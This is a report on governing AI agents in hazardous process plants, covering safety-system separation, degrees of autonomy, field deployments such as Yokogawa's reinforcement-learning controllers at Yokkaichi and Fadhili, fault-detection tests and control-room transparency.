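# Governing autonomous AI agents in high-risk industrial operations

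## Industrial control, its safety layers and the place of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose actions towards a goal and carries them out through tools or control signals. Such agents have begun to adjust process units, route maintenance work and advise control rooms in plants where an error can injure people or release toxic material. Governing them means deciding what they may do, who is responsible for them, and how people detect and stop an agent that is going wrong. Many of these decisions depend on the plant around the agent. Refineries, gas plants and chemical works had layers of automation and protection long before machine learning, and how dangerous an agent is can depend on which layer it works in.

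### From the valve to the business network

Engineers often sort a plant's equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which run from the hardware touching the process up to the company's office computers. In a loop that heats a vessel with steam, for example, the temperature sensor and the steam valve are at level 0. A local controller at level 1 compares the measured temperature with a set value and opens or closes the valve. Level 2 holds the screens and supervisory computers that the control-room operator, the person running the process on that shift, uses to monitor many such loops and change their set values. Level 3 serves the whole site and includes the historian, a database that stores past readings such as the vessel's temperature. Levels 4 and 5 are ordinary business networks. Operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, covers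 levels 0 to 3.

Nine cyber agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have placed uses of AI in the same hierarchy. Their table in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) includes both established and potential uses.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
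|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory and distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
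| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems, historians | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | AI agents and language models that improve workflows; joint analysis of plant and IT data |

Predictive models are used mostly on the plant floor, while large language models, which generate text from written prompts, are used mostly in the offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant. AI agents are named only at levels 4 and 5. No entry describes software that writes a new set value to a running process, though the controllers that balance loads come close.

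Some agents do write set values, for instance at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such an agent may run on a server at level 2 or 3 but still affect level 0, because its output becomes the target for a controller that moves a valve. Office software can also affect equipment, though more slowly, for example through a work order that sends a technician to take a pump out of service. The lowest level an agent can affect therefore matters more than the level it runs on.

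### Basic control, alarms and the safety system

The temperature loop is part of the basic control system, the ordinary automation that keeps a process at its set values. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants, formally defines this control system. The first edition, replaced in 2016, described a system that takes in signals from the process, other equipment and operators, and makes the process run in the desired manner (IEC, 2003). The definition excludes anything that performs a safety function with a claimed safety integrity level, one of four grades of reliability.

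When the process leaves its normal range and needs timely action, an alarm alerts the control-room operator. According to *Control systems*, an older guidance text from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, designers typically assume that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim one in a hundred at best. These figures are design assumptions, not failure rates observed in control rooms. A plant that relies on its operators to fail less than one time in ten has to treat the alarm and the operator together as safety equipment, with a matching reliability target.

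The safety system, known in standards as a safety instrumented system, is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. It consists of sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with limits, and final elements such as shut-off valves. HSE distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip detects that the process has passed a set point and acts to restore safety; it should not reset itself without good justification. An interlock blocks a command that could start a hazard, whether a person or the control system issued it, so it would also block such a command from an AI agent. Protections with no software, such as relief valves and the walls around storage tanks, back up the instruments.

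A safe state is a condition of the plant in which the hazard in question cannot develop. Often this means the plant is off, but IEC notes that a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states, and that in some situations a safe state exists only while something keeps controlling the process. A reactor that needs cooling is an example. Closing a valve or cutting the power is a passive measure. HSE warns that active measures, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops a reaction, depend heavily on power, air and other utilities that may fail at the same moment. Anyone who wants to switch off an agent has to know whether the process it is running needs continued control to stay safe.

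How fast all of this must happen depends on the process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines this in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. The period begins in the same way whether the cause is a broken pump or a bad command from an agent. A diagram in the trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) splits it into the time the process takes to reach the trip point, when the safety system starts to act, and the response time that remains. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pump fails, that the temperature takes seven minutes to reach the trip point, and that the vessel would burst twelve minutes after the failure. The process safety time is twelve minutes, but the safety system has only five in which to close its valves and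 halt the rise. The alarm sounds before the trip so that the operator can prevent it, which leaves the operator only part of the first seven minutes. IEC 61511 requires designers to define, for every safety function, a response time that brings the process to a safe state within the process safety time, according to a speaker who reads out the requirement in the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety consultancy.

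### Why the safety system stays separate

The case for separation is largely arithmetic. Suppose control failures that would lead to an accident if nothing intervened occur with frequency *f*, and the safety system fails with probability *p* when one of them occurs. If the two kinds of failure are independent, accidents happen with frequency *f* × *p*. HSE accepts no claim better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or roughly eleven years, for an ordinary control system. If *f* has that value and the safety system fails one time in a hundred, an illustrative figure, there would be about one accident in 1,100 years.

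If the two systems share a sensor, a power supply or a piece of software, so that one control failure in ten also disables the safety system, the accident frequency becomes *f* × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one accident in 105 years. Most of the protection is lost, even though each system is as reliable as before when tested alone. IEC calls these dependent failures, meaning that their joint probability is not the simple product of their individual probabilities. HSE's remedies are to physically separate sensors, wiring and logic, to use different technology for different protective systems, and to consider everything the systems still share, including where they are housed and who maintains them.

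By the same formula, an agent can affect safety even when it has no connection to the safety system. If it drives the process to its limits ten times as often, *f* rises tenfold and so does the accident frequency, even though the safety system is sound. HSE says designers should have considered how often and in what ways ordinary controls fail, where their failure can raise the number of demands on a safety system. That text predates the current generation of agents, but the same reasoning applies to them. It weakens the argument that an agent needs little scrutiny because the trips will catch its errors. The trips will catch most of them, but the plant's risk calculation assumed a certain number of demands.

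Putting a learned model inside the safety system would be a larger step. CISA and its partner agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can fabricate plausible but false answers.

### Control agents, language-model agents and fixed automation

Most industrial automation contains no agent, meaning software that carries out actions chosen by a learned model. In ladder logic, the traditional programming method for plant controllers, an engineer writes each rule and a colleague can read it before anyone installs it. A welding robot that repeats a programmed path is also fixed automation. CISA uses the term "AI" more broadly than this section does, counting some rule-based systems, including ladder logic, among AI techniques. A model that predicts bearing failure and displays a warning is not an agent, because it doesn't act on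 its prediction. It would become one if it were connected to the maintenance system and ordered the repair itself.

A control agent sets process values such as flows and temperatures. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, a method in which the software tries many actions, commonly in a simulator, and a numerical reward strengthens those that lead to good results. Training produces a function that maps sensor readings to settings. A language-model agent runs on a large language model; it reads data, plans steps and calls software tools. According to the trade publication TechTarget, language-model and similar agents in industry mostly coordinate work. They help decide which job needs attention, which technician should go, which part the repair requires, and when a person should review a recommendation. TechTarget reports that agents still rarely run equipment without oversight.

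How a plant can limit an agent depends on what the agent produces. A control agent produces numbers, and a few lines of conventional code can reject any number outside an allowed range. A language-model agent produces text and tool calls, which have no natural upper or lower limit, so the practical way to limit it is to restrict the tools and records it can reach. A company could give a language-model agent a tool that changes set values, and that agent would need both kinds of limit.

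### What is new for governance

Conventional plant safety relies on review before operation. Engineers examine the logic, test it, approve it and then control every change. With an agent, they can still examine the model, the tests and the limits, but the agent computes its actions only at run time. Approving the agent therefore means approving a range of possible behaviour, most of which nobody has examined.

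That behaviour is also hard to predict, for reasons that differ between agents. Developers of language models usually build in randomness, as CISA notes, so the same input can lead to different outputs. A control agent may respond identically every time and still surprise its owners, because nobody can work out its rule by inspecting the trained model. Agents can also drift, gradually losing accuracy as the plant, its sensors or its inputs move away from what the model was trained on. Sudden, unfamiliar conditions may be worse. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that a system without adequate rules for the conditions it faces may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The argument draws on the literature on crises and automation rather than a plant trial, but it concerns abnormal conditions, when a plant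 most needs its controls to work.

An agent usually depends on several companies. One trains the model, another supplies the control system, an integrator connects the two, and a managed service provider may keep them running. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which CISA notes may need an internet connection to function. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating operational decisions to such systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. The main safety standard, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), sets out what a safety system must achieve but expressly leaves who must achieve it to safety planning, project management and national regulations. The plant operator, the company that runs the installation and carries the legal duty for its safety, has to make the division of responsibility explicit.

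Four controls address these difficulties. Transparency means that control-room operators, auditors and investigators can find out what an agent did and on what basis. Allocated accountability means deciding, before the agent starts work, who must do each task and who answers for harm. Monitoring means that those who run the agent continuously measure its behaviour, while audit means that someone independent examines the agent, its records and its controls. Both must be backed by the power to disable the agent, because otherwise their findings have no effect. Human intervention points are defined places in an agent's work where a person must or may approve, change or stop an action. The nine agencies' advice on oversight and failsafes overlaps with much of this.

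### An invented example: a gas-sweetening unit

This example uses an invented plant that removes hydrogen sulphide, a highly toxic gas, from natural gas. The natural gas rises through a tall column called the absorber, while a solution of amine, a chemical that takes up hydrogen sulphide, flows down through it. The treated gas leaves through an outlet at the top. The loaded solution flows to a second column, the regenerator, where heat from steam drives off the hydrogen sulphide, and pumps then return the amine to the absorber. If the regenerator gets too little steam, the returning solution still carries hydrogen sulphide, and if the pumps circulate too little solution, there is not enough amine to take up all the hydrogen sulphide in the incoming gas. Too much steam or circulation wastes energy, and the reason to install an agent is to reduce that waste.

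A control agent adjusts the steam flow and the amine circulation to minimise energy use while keeping the treated gas within specification. It can move each flow up to 5 percent above or below a baseline that the control-room operator has set. The limit applies to the total change from that baseline, not to each move, so a series of small steps cannot take the process far from it. The basic control system enforces these operating limits from outside the agent and rejects any request beyond them. If someone disables the agent, a conventional controller, called the fallback controller, takes over both flows. A separate safety system with its own analyser shuts the gas outlet if hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas is too high. The agent cannot write to that system or change its trip point.

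Suppose the agent has just cut steam and circulation by the full 5 percent when the incoming gas turns richer in hydrogen sulphide than anything in its training data. Every command so far was within limits. Hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas climbs, and an alarm sounds. If the control-room operator doesn't raise both flows in time, the safety system closes the outlet to keep the toxic gas out of the pipeline. The plant is then in a safe state for that hazard, but gas keeps arriving at the inlet, so the pressure in the absorber rises until the plant flares the gas or someone stops the supply upstream.

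## What agents do in plants today, and with how much autonomy

The agent in the gas-sweetening example adjusts two flows without human approval. Its owners could instead have had the same trained model display recommendations on a screen and left the control-room operator to adjust the flows. The operator could then have stopped a bad decision before it affected the process. An agent's degree of autonomy is what it may do without a person, and the company running the plant chooses it separately from the model. A supplier's announcement that calls an agent "autonomous" may not make clear which degree was chosen, so the possible degrees need definitions.

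### Five degrees of autonomy

| Degree | What the agent does alone | What people do | In the gas-sweetening unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads data and reports what it finds | Interpret the report and decide whether to act | Warns that the amine is taking up less hydrogen sulphide than usual |
| Recommend | Proposes a specific action | Carry out the action or ignore it | Suggests 2 percent less steam; the operator enters the new value by hand |
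| Act after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once someone agrees | Approve or reject each action | Writes the new steam flow after the operator presses "accept" |
| Act within limits under supervision | Acts repeatedly inside its operating limits | Watch, override or disable it | Moves both flows by up to 5 percent while the operator watches |
| Act unsupervised | Acts repeatedly with nobody assigned to watch | Set the limits beforehand and read the records afterwards | Runs both flows overnight with no one responsible for watching it |

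Software that only observes equipment or makes recommendations about it still counts as an agent if it does other things by itself, such as opening a maintenance case. But its output affects the equipment only if a person acts on it.

Engineers and regulators often describe the same choice by a person's position relative to a decision loop. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four such oversight modes for critical infrastructure. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves, which corresponds to acting after approval. Recommending also fits this mode, since nothing happens unless someone carries out the advice. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can interrupt it, override it or take back control. This corresponds to supervised action within limits. With a human out of the loop, the system acts unsupervised, though Sharma and Pursiainen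 still assume predefined safety constraints and a fallback.

In their remaining mode, human in command, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works within them. This mode is not a further step in autonomy and can coexist with any of the others. In the gas-sweetening unit, the people who chose the 5 percent limit are in command, while the control-room operator on shift is on the loop.

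When a person is in the loop, an action can't go ahead without their approval, whereas when they are on the loop, it goes ahead unless they intervene. The boundary between being on the loop and out of it is less firm, because a supervisor needs enough time to intervene. Suppose, with invented figures, that hydrogen sulphide can climb from its normal value to the trip point in four minutes, and that an operator busy with another unit needs six minutes to notice and respond. That operator is formally on the loop but effectively out of it, because they can't respond before the trip point is reached.

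Sharma and Pursiainen propose that power grids automate millisecond load balancing, because people are too slow to do it. They propose that a person should approve high-consequence steps, such as restoring service after a failure. Predictive maintenance and steady operation would run with a human on the loop. They treat these modes as ideal types that one installation may combine or switch between.

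The harm an agent can do depends on what it can control as well as on its degree of autonomy. An unsupervised agent that can change one steam flow by 1 percent may do less harm than one that can stop a compressor after a hurried approval. TechTarget advises buyers to ask what an agent may do without approval, which systems it can access, and what happens if its data are stale or incomplete.

### Control agents on running processes

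Much of the evidence from plants about agents that act directly on a process comes from one supplier, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa. In early 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an agent control a distillation column at JSR's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature.

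Waste heat and steam warm the column. In its Korean-language case study, Yokogawa explains that a fluctuating liquid level lowers product quality, while heavy steam use wastes energy. Keeping the level steady without using too much steam meant adjusting two valves in the heating system, and changes in the weather kept disturbing the balance. The plant had tried the usual tools, PID control and advanced process control. A PID controller, the standard kind for a single loop, corrects a valve according to the size, duration and rate of change of the error. Advanced process control uses a mathematical model of the process to coordinate several loops. Neither could fully handle the column, so operators set the valves by hand.

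The project team built a simulation of the plant and trained the agent in it by reinforcement learning, using the Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) algorithm. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the algorithm in 2018. After training, the agent controlled the real valves from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* gives the total as 840 hours, or 35 full days.

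In Yokogawa's trial, an agent trained in a simulator took over a job that people had done by hand and kept it for five weeks, or 840 hours. Yokogawa (2022) drew a broader conclusion, announcing that the test confirmed that reinforcement learning can be safely applied in an actual plant. But the trial provides very little evidence about how often the agent would fail dangerously. The best rate that HSE says an ordinary control system may claim is one failure per 100,000 hours, and the trial lasted less than one percent of that time. It also took place entirely in winter, although weather was one of the main disturbances.

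The agent's later use is stronger evidence against the objection about the weather than against the one about rare failures. The agent went on to control the column for almost a year, and ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's elastomers business, then formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023). Yokogawa described this as the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. That claim rests on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics, which would have missed any adoption that had not been made public.

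Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, a copy of the same announcement, includes Yokogawa's figure of 40 percent less steam and carbon dioxide than under manual control. Without a comparison to another automatic controller, the figure doesn't show how much of the saving required a learned model. More recent coverage is not independent either. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which presents the project as a blueprint for others.

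### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

The installation at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia goes further, because several agents work together on a unit that handles toxic gas. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that it had commissioned them. They use the same FKDPP algorithm to control acid gas removal, the same kind of process as in the gas-sweetening example.

Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it, and evaluated their reliability and validity. It then connected them to CENTUM VP, its integrated production control system, so that they would work with the plant's existing safety functions. The agents went into service in three phases, optimising more sections of the unit in each phase until they had autonomous control of its core process. A phased start lets engineers observe an agent on a smaller part of the process before they trust it with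 more. The announcement does not include the operating limits, the tests an agent had to pass before the next phase, or what takes over when someone disables an agent.

In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and electrical power use by about 5 percent. The process was also more stable and operators intervened manually much less, even as ambient conditions changed. Yokogawa, the supplier, published these preliminary figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* repeats the figures from the announcement and does not independently confirm them.

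None of the figures measures safety, which makes the savings hard to interpret. A gas-sweetening unit can use less steam and amine because the old settings wasted them, or because the new settings leave a smaller margin before hydrogen sulphide passes into the treated gas. These explanations can't be distinguished from an energy bill alone. An outsider would also need the hydrogen sulphide content of the treated gas and the number of alarms and trips, both before and after the change. More frequent trips would mean a higher accident risk, regardless of the energy savings. It is also quite possible that the more stable process made trips rarer, in which case the agents improved safety.

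The fall in manual intervention is also ambiguous. Operators may step in less because the process is steadier, or because they trust the agents more and watch them less closely. Fadhili is best classed as action under supervision, since operators still intervene at times. Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations only "to a certain extent", and the savings do not measure how far that ability goes.

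### Agents that prepare work for people

Other agents gather information and leave the decision to people. The Egyptian Refining Company is piloting one that looks for early signs of equipment failure, according to EnterpriseAM's *ERC is piloting new AI agent to predict equipment failures* (2026). The agent compares pressure, temperature, vibration and flow with patterns that preceded past failures. When it finds a match, it assembles a maintenance case by itself, with earlier work orders, root-cause reports on past failures, and the stock status or delivery time of spare parts. Maintenance and reliability engineers then validate the case and schedule an outage.

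The refinery has a strong reason to want early warnings. Ahmed Heikal, the chairman of Qalaa Holdings, says each day offline costs $5 million and a restart takes seven days, or $35 million per outage. A false warning that led to a shutdown would also be expensive, which is a good reason to keep the engineers in the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen would permit more autonomy for this kind of work than the refinery does.

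The engineers see only the cases that the agent opens. Their review can stop a wrong action but does little to catch a problem the agent missed, so the refinery still needs its ordinary inspections and alarms.

At cement plants, an energy management system from ASEC Automation reads process data and recommends set values for grinding, which uses about 40 percent of a plant's power. EnterpriseAM reports no measured results for this system or for the refinery pilot.

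Agents that coordinate maintenance need access to several company systems. TechTarget lists asset histories and open work orders, stock and purchasing records, technicians' schedules, and factory-floor instructions and machine status. This access does not give an agent control of any equipment, but the agent's mistakes can still affect the plant through work orders.

Sources disagree about how widely companies use these agents. TechTarget calls adoption in production limited, citing a 2026 qualitative study of industrial AI that it does not name. Many organisations in that study reported difficulty verifying agents' outputs, coping with variation between runs, and supplying knowledge specific to their field. They also lacked standards for qualifying agents for production work. Companies that could not yet prove an agent was reliable kept people checking its output. Because the study is qualitative,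 it cannot measure how common these obstacles are.

Automation World's *A 13-Year Evolution* takes the opposite view, that AI in industry "has moved from pilot to operating capability". The article draws on an August 2026 forum at which nearly 30 technology providers showed their products, so it is better evidence of what companies can buy than of what plants run. The agents it describes return decisions with human approval built in, so the two accounts differ less than they first appear to. Neither describes a language-model agent that runs a hazardous process by itself.

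Suppliers are now announcing agents that would do more. Chemical Processing reports that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing agents to recommend or initiate corrective actions, initially for control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy use. The companies say that plant personnel will keep control of critical decisions. They intend to build on a system that the Chilean pulp and paper producer CMPC has used for three years, but only for monitoring.

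ControlRooms, a software company in Texas, launched a system of four agents in September 2026. It says they learn how thousands of process variables normally move together and report departures before conventional alarms sound, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. An earlier warning would leave operators more of the process safety time to respond. But the agents could also add to the warnings operators have to check, so their rate of false warnings matters as much as how early they warn.

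A partnership between the automation company ABB and the software company Cognite would bring agents closer to a plant's protective layers. Verdict's *ABB, Cognite partner to enhance industrial workflows with agentic AI* describes a plan to add agents to two existing ABB products, with the oil and gas producer Aker BP as the first customer. One product compares a plant's process safety design with how the plant actually runs. The other documents alarms and supports alarm rationalisation, the review in which engineers decide which alarms a plant needs and how urgent each one is. An agent working on this review would not operate any valves, but a bad suggestion could lead engineers to remove or downgrade an alarm that an operator later needs. The companies expect faster risk assessments and fewer human errors, but have so far described these only as possible benefits.

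### Whether language-model agents notice a fault

Approval and supervision both work better if the agent can tell when something is wrong. RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested whether AI agents could do this in a simulated sawmill, according to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. The agents had to monitor a kiln that dries timber, diagnose faults, and request actions within preset limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to show wrong values, none of the AI models identified the fault. No alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged.

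A slowly drifting sensor is harder to catch than a broken one because its readings stay plausible. A controller that relies on the sensor can hide the error further. Suppose a humidity sensor reads five percentage points too high and the target is 60 percent. The controller dries the air until the display shows 60, when the true value is 55. Only other evidence, such as a second sensor or the condition of the wood, can then reveal the problem.

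The preset limits gave no protection here because they restrict what an agent does, and this agent failed to act. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish errors of omission, when a system fails to act, from errors of commission, when it acts wrongly. In the gas-sweetening unit, if the analyser drifted and read too low, an agent could cut steam while the treated gas became more toxic. The operating limits would cap the cut, and the safety system would still close the outlet, but only because it has its own analyser.

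The experiment is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. Elektroniktidningen's account does not name the models, give the number of runs or list the actions the agents could request, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate or compare models. It also mentions no comparison with human operators or conventional fault-detection software, and a drifting sensor might well have misled them too.

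Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says much of an agent's ability comes from its tools, which determine what it can see and what damage it can do. RISE also emphasises context. Fifty degrees is normal in a timber kiln but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system, and an agent can't tell from the number alone which system it is looking at. RISE is therefore developing ways to label each reading with what it measures, its unit, the sensor's location and the range of reasonable values. The labels should prevent that confusion. They may help less with slow drift, since a drifting reading can stay within its reasonable range for a long time.

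The work is part of a project that the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova is funding with 11.8 million kronor until April 2029. According to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the plan includes robust AI close to the process and pilots in real industrial environments. The pilots could provide the field data that the simulation cannot.

Researchers have also begun to build standard tests. *FactoryBench* (Merzouki et al., 2026) tests language models and models for time series, which are sequences of measurements over time, on four levels of questions about sensor data from two robot arms. For the gas-sweetening unit, similar questions could cover the current state (is amine circulation lower than usual?), an intervention (what happens to the hydrogen sulphide if steam falls by 5 percent?), a counterfactual (would the alarm have sounded if nobody had cut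 the steam an hour earlier?) and a decision (what should be done now?). These levels match the degrees of autonomy fairly well. An agent that only observes needs only to understand the current state, whereas one that changes flows has to predict the effects of its own actions correctly.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that automate the management of industrial equipment, such as data-centre chillers and wind farms. It is closer to the maintenance work that companies are now giving to agents than *FactoryBench* is, which deals more with the physics of a machine. Neither covers a chemical process with a toxic or explosive inventory.

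A question-and-answer test such as *FactoryBench* also favours the model more than the kiln experiment did, because the question directs the model's attention to the problem. In the kiln, nobody asked whether the humidity sensor was still accurate, so the agents had to raise the matter themselves. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can monitor a plant unsupervised.

### Which degrees have field evidence

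The best field evidence is for agents that act within limits under supervision, which is more autonomy than most companies give their agents. This evidence comes from the Yokkaichi column and the Fadhili gas plant, and in both cases the supplier reported the results. The results cover energy use, product quality and stable operation. They show that control agents can run these processes well, but do not include a rate of dangerous failures.

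This evidence doesn't carry over to language-model agents. The agents at Yokkaichi and Fadhili each do one narrow job that they learned in a simulator of the plant, and they output a number that ordinary code can restrict. A language-model agent that diagnoses faults across a site has a much wider task, and the kiln simulation raises doubt about whether it can yet reliably notice a slow fault.

The Egyptian refinery and the cement plants use agents to observe and recommend, but there are no published outcomes. Agents that act after approval appear mainly in suppliers' descriptions of their products. None of these deployments provides evidence that an agent can safely run a hazardous process unsupervised.

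## Transparency: what operators, auditors and investigators need to see

Yokogawa's announcement about the Fadhili agents doesn't give their operating limits, so outsiders can't judge how much harm the agents could do. The plant's own operators may still be able to see those limits on a screen. People use "transparency" to mean both disclosure to outsiders and visibility to operators, among other things, so it helps to separate four meanings.

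Disclosure is what the supplier tells the buyer, such as how it trained the agent and where the agent failed in tests. Observability is what the control room can see now, such as how far the agent has moved the steam flow from its baseline. Traceability is what someone can reconstruct later from records. Explanation is an account of why the agent acted as it did. A plant can have any one of these without the rest. It might log every command an agent sends without anyone knowing why the agent sent them, or have long test reports on an agent but no screen that shows its current settings.

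Other writers make slightly different distinctions. CISA uses "explainability" for the reasoning behind a single decision and "transparency" for openness about how the whole system works. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) pair comprehensibility with traceability. Operators need to comprehend the automation so that they can predict it and rely on it appropriately, while licence holders and regulators need to be able to trace how and why it failed.

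### What each reader needs

The working group on P7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, identified five groups with different needs: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the wider public. In a plant, the engineers who decide whether to install the agent need information about it before any of these groups do.

| Reader | When they read | What must be available |
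|---|---|---|
| Engineers who buy and approve the agent | Before installation and before each update | The range of process conditions in the training data; test results, including failures; where the model runs and what it connects to; how to disable it |
| Control-room operators | During the shift, often within seconds | Whether the agent is active and what it may do without them; how far it has moved each flow and how much room remains; which of its inputs are missing or old |
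| Auditors | At planned intervals | Every version of the model and its limits, with the approvals; complete logs, including rejected requests and human overrides; proof that the limits work when someone tests them |
| Investigators | After an incident, perhaps months later | Readings, commands, alarms and human actions on one clock; the exact model version, in a form they can run again; what the screens displayed at the time |

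CISA notes that regulators may also require an audit trail, but warns that a robust one can be hard to produce for an AI system's decisions.

### What suppliers disclose

The most detailed survey of disclosure, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers office and consumer agents. The team examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025, filling in 45 fields for each from public documents, demos and correspondence with developers. Eight of the fields concerned safety and evaluation, and the team found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. Agents for business workflows had no public information for 66 percent of their safety entries, compared with 44 percent for chat agents.

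Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a document in which the developer reports tests of a system's abilities and risks. Developers disclosed no results of internal safety tests for 25 agents, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Among the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for four, according to the project's website, AI Agent Index (2025). Many developers publish documents about the underlying model, but these are a poor substitute because the damage an agent can do depends largely on its tools.

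These figures should be applied to industry with care, because Staufer and colleagues excluded agents built for a single field, such as a control agent for a gas plant, from the index. They also counted only information that was public or that developers gave them, whereas a refinery spending millions can ask for confidential test reports. The figures are most relevant to a company that wants to build a maintenance assistant on a general business platform. The platform's developer cannot foresee every use, and the company cannot inspect the model, so each lacks information the other has.

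The contract is the buyer's best chance to obtain missing information about an AI product. CISA advises plants to require explicit details of every AI feature, a list of the product's software components, the location of the supplier's models, and a policy on whether the supplier may train on plant data. It also recommends asking whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the supplier's cloud.

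Under another of CISA's terms, which applies long after the purchase, the supplier should tell its customers if it discovers signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Suppose a second gas plant uses the same agent and finds that it cuts steam too far whenever someone recalibrates an analyser. Without a duty to notify, the supplier might fix the fault at that plant and leave its other customers to discover it themselves.

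### What the control room should display

Engineers receive disclosures months before the operator has to act. The closest evidence on the effects of live displays comes from nuclear power and concerns conventional automation rather than learned agents. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of an entire plant.

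In two of the experiments, displays showed the activity of individual automated components, such as controllers, interlocks and protective functions. The results appeared to confirm that this helps human performance. In the remaining experiment, software took over carrying out operating procedures, and dedicated displays represented it as an agent, but the same benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle of making automation visible to agents.

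The agent in the gas-sweetening unit resembles both set-ups. It adjusts two ordinary controllers, which suggests that a simple indication beside each flow would help. But it also takes over a task that an operator used to perform, and transparency didn't help in the set-up where software did that. This may be because an operator can check a single valve at a glance but has to keep track of a sequence of decisions to follow an agent, or because those particular agent displays were poor. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. A learned agent would probably be harder to follow than software working through a written procedure.

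Results from military research are similarly mixed. Under its leading design model, Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT), a display should present an agent's goals, its reasons and the outcomes it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on SAT and found that task performance improved in some and did not match the predictions in others. Several of the studies did not report on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. One found small gains in situation awareness and another found none. Designers had also interpreted the model so differently that the experiments did not all test the same thing.

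Critics of transparent displays object that more information burdens the operator. Skraaning and colleagues expect information overload if designers expose everything about advanced automation, and cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which visible automation distracted operators from their core tasks. A less obvious danger is that operators may check the automation less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency left workload unchanged and did not make decisions more accurate, but participants checked the automation less. The paper counts the reduced checking as a benefit, but in a plant it would be one only if the agent were reliable enough to justify it.

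Findings on transparency are mixed. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that greater transparency made people use automation more accurately, but letting them choose how much to see brought no further gain over a fixed setting.

A plant can answer much of the objection by separating what it displays from what it records. Investigators need every reading the agent received, but those readings don't have to appear on the operator's screen. Some information is also more useful before a shift than during it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect decision aid in a simplified ship-collision task. Participants followed the aid more and performed better when they were told in advance which features of the situation it used. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation did not help.

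The separation still doesn't settle what to show on the screen, and showing too little can be fatal. Boeing installed software called MCAS on its 737 MAX to push the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed the function was fail-safe, left it out of the flight crew's manual, and gave pilots no way to see when it was active. In two crashes, faulty sensors triggered the software, and the crews fought a system they could not see or understand. Yet, as Skraaning and colleagues point out, car makers hide electronic stability control in much the same way, and it saves thousands of lives a year.

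They leave the choice between visible and invisible automation as a research question. A reasonable rule for plants is to make automation visible if a person has to take over when it goes wrong. Drivers do not have to take over from stability control, but the pilots had to counteract MCAS. In the gas-sweetening unit, the operator has to raise both flows when the hydrogen sulphide alarm sounds, so the screen should show how far the agent has cut them. A line such as "steam 5 percent below baseline, at limit" would be enough.

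### A log entry for the gas-sweetening agent

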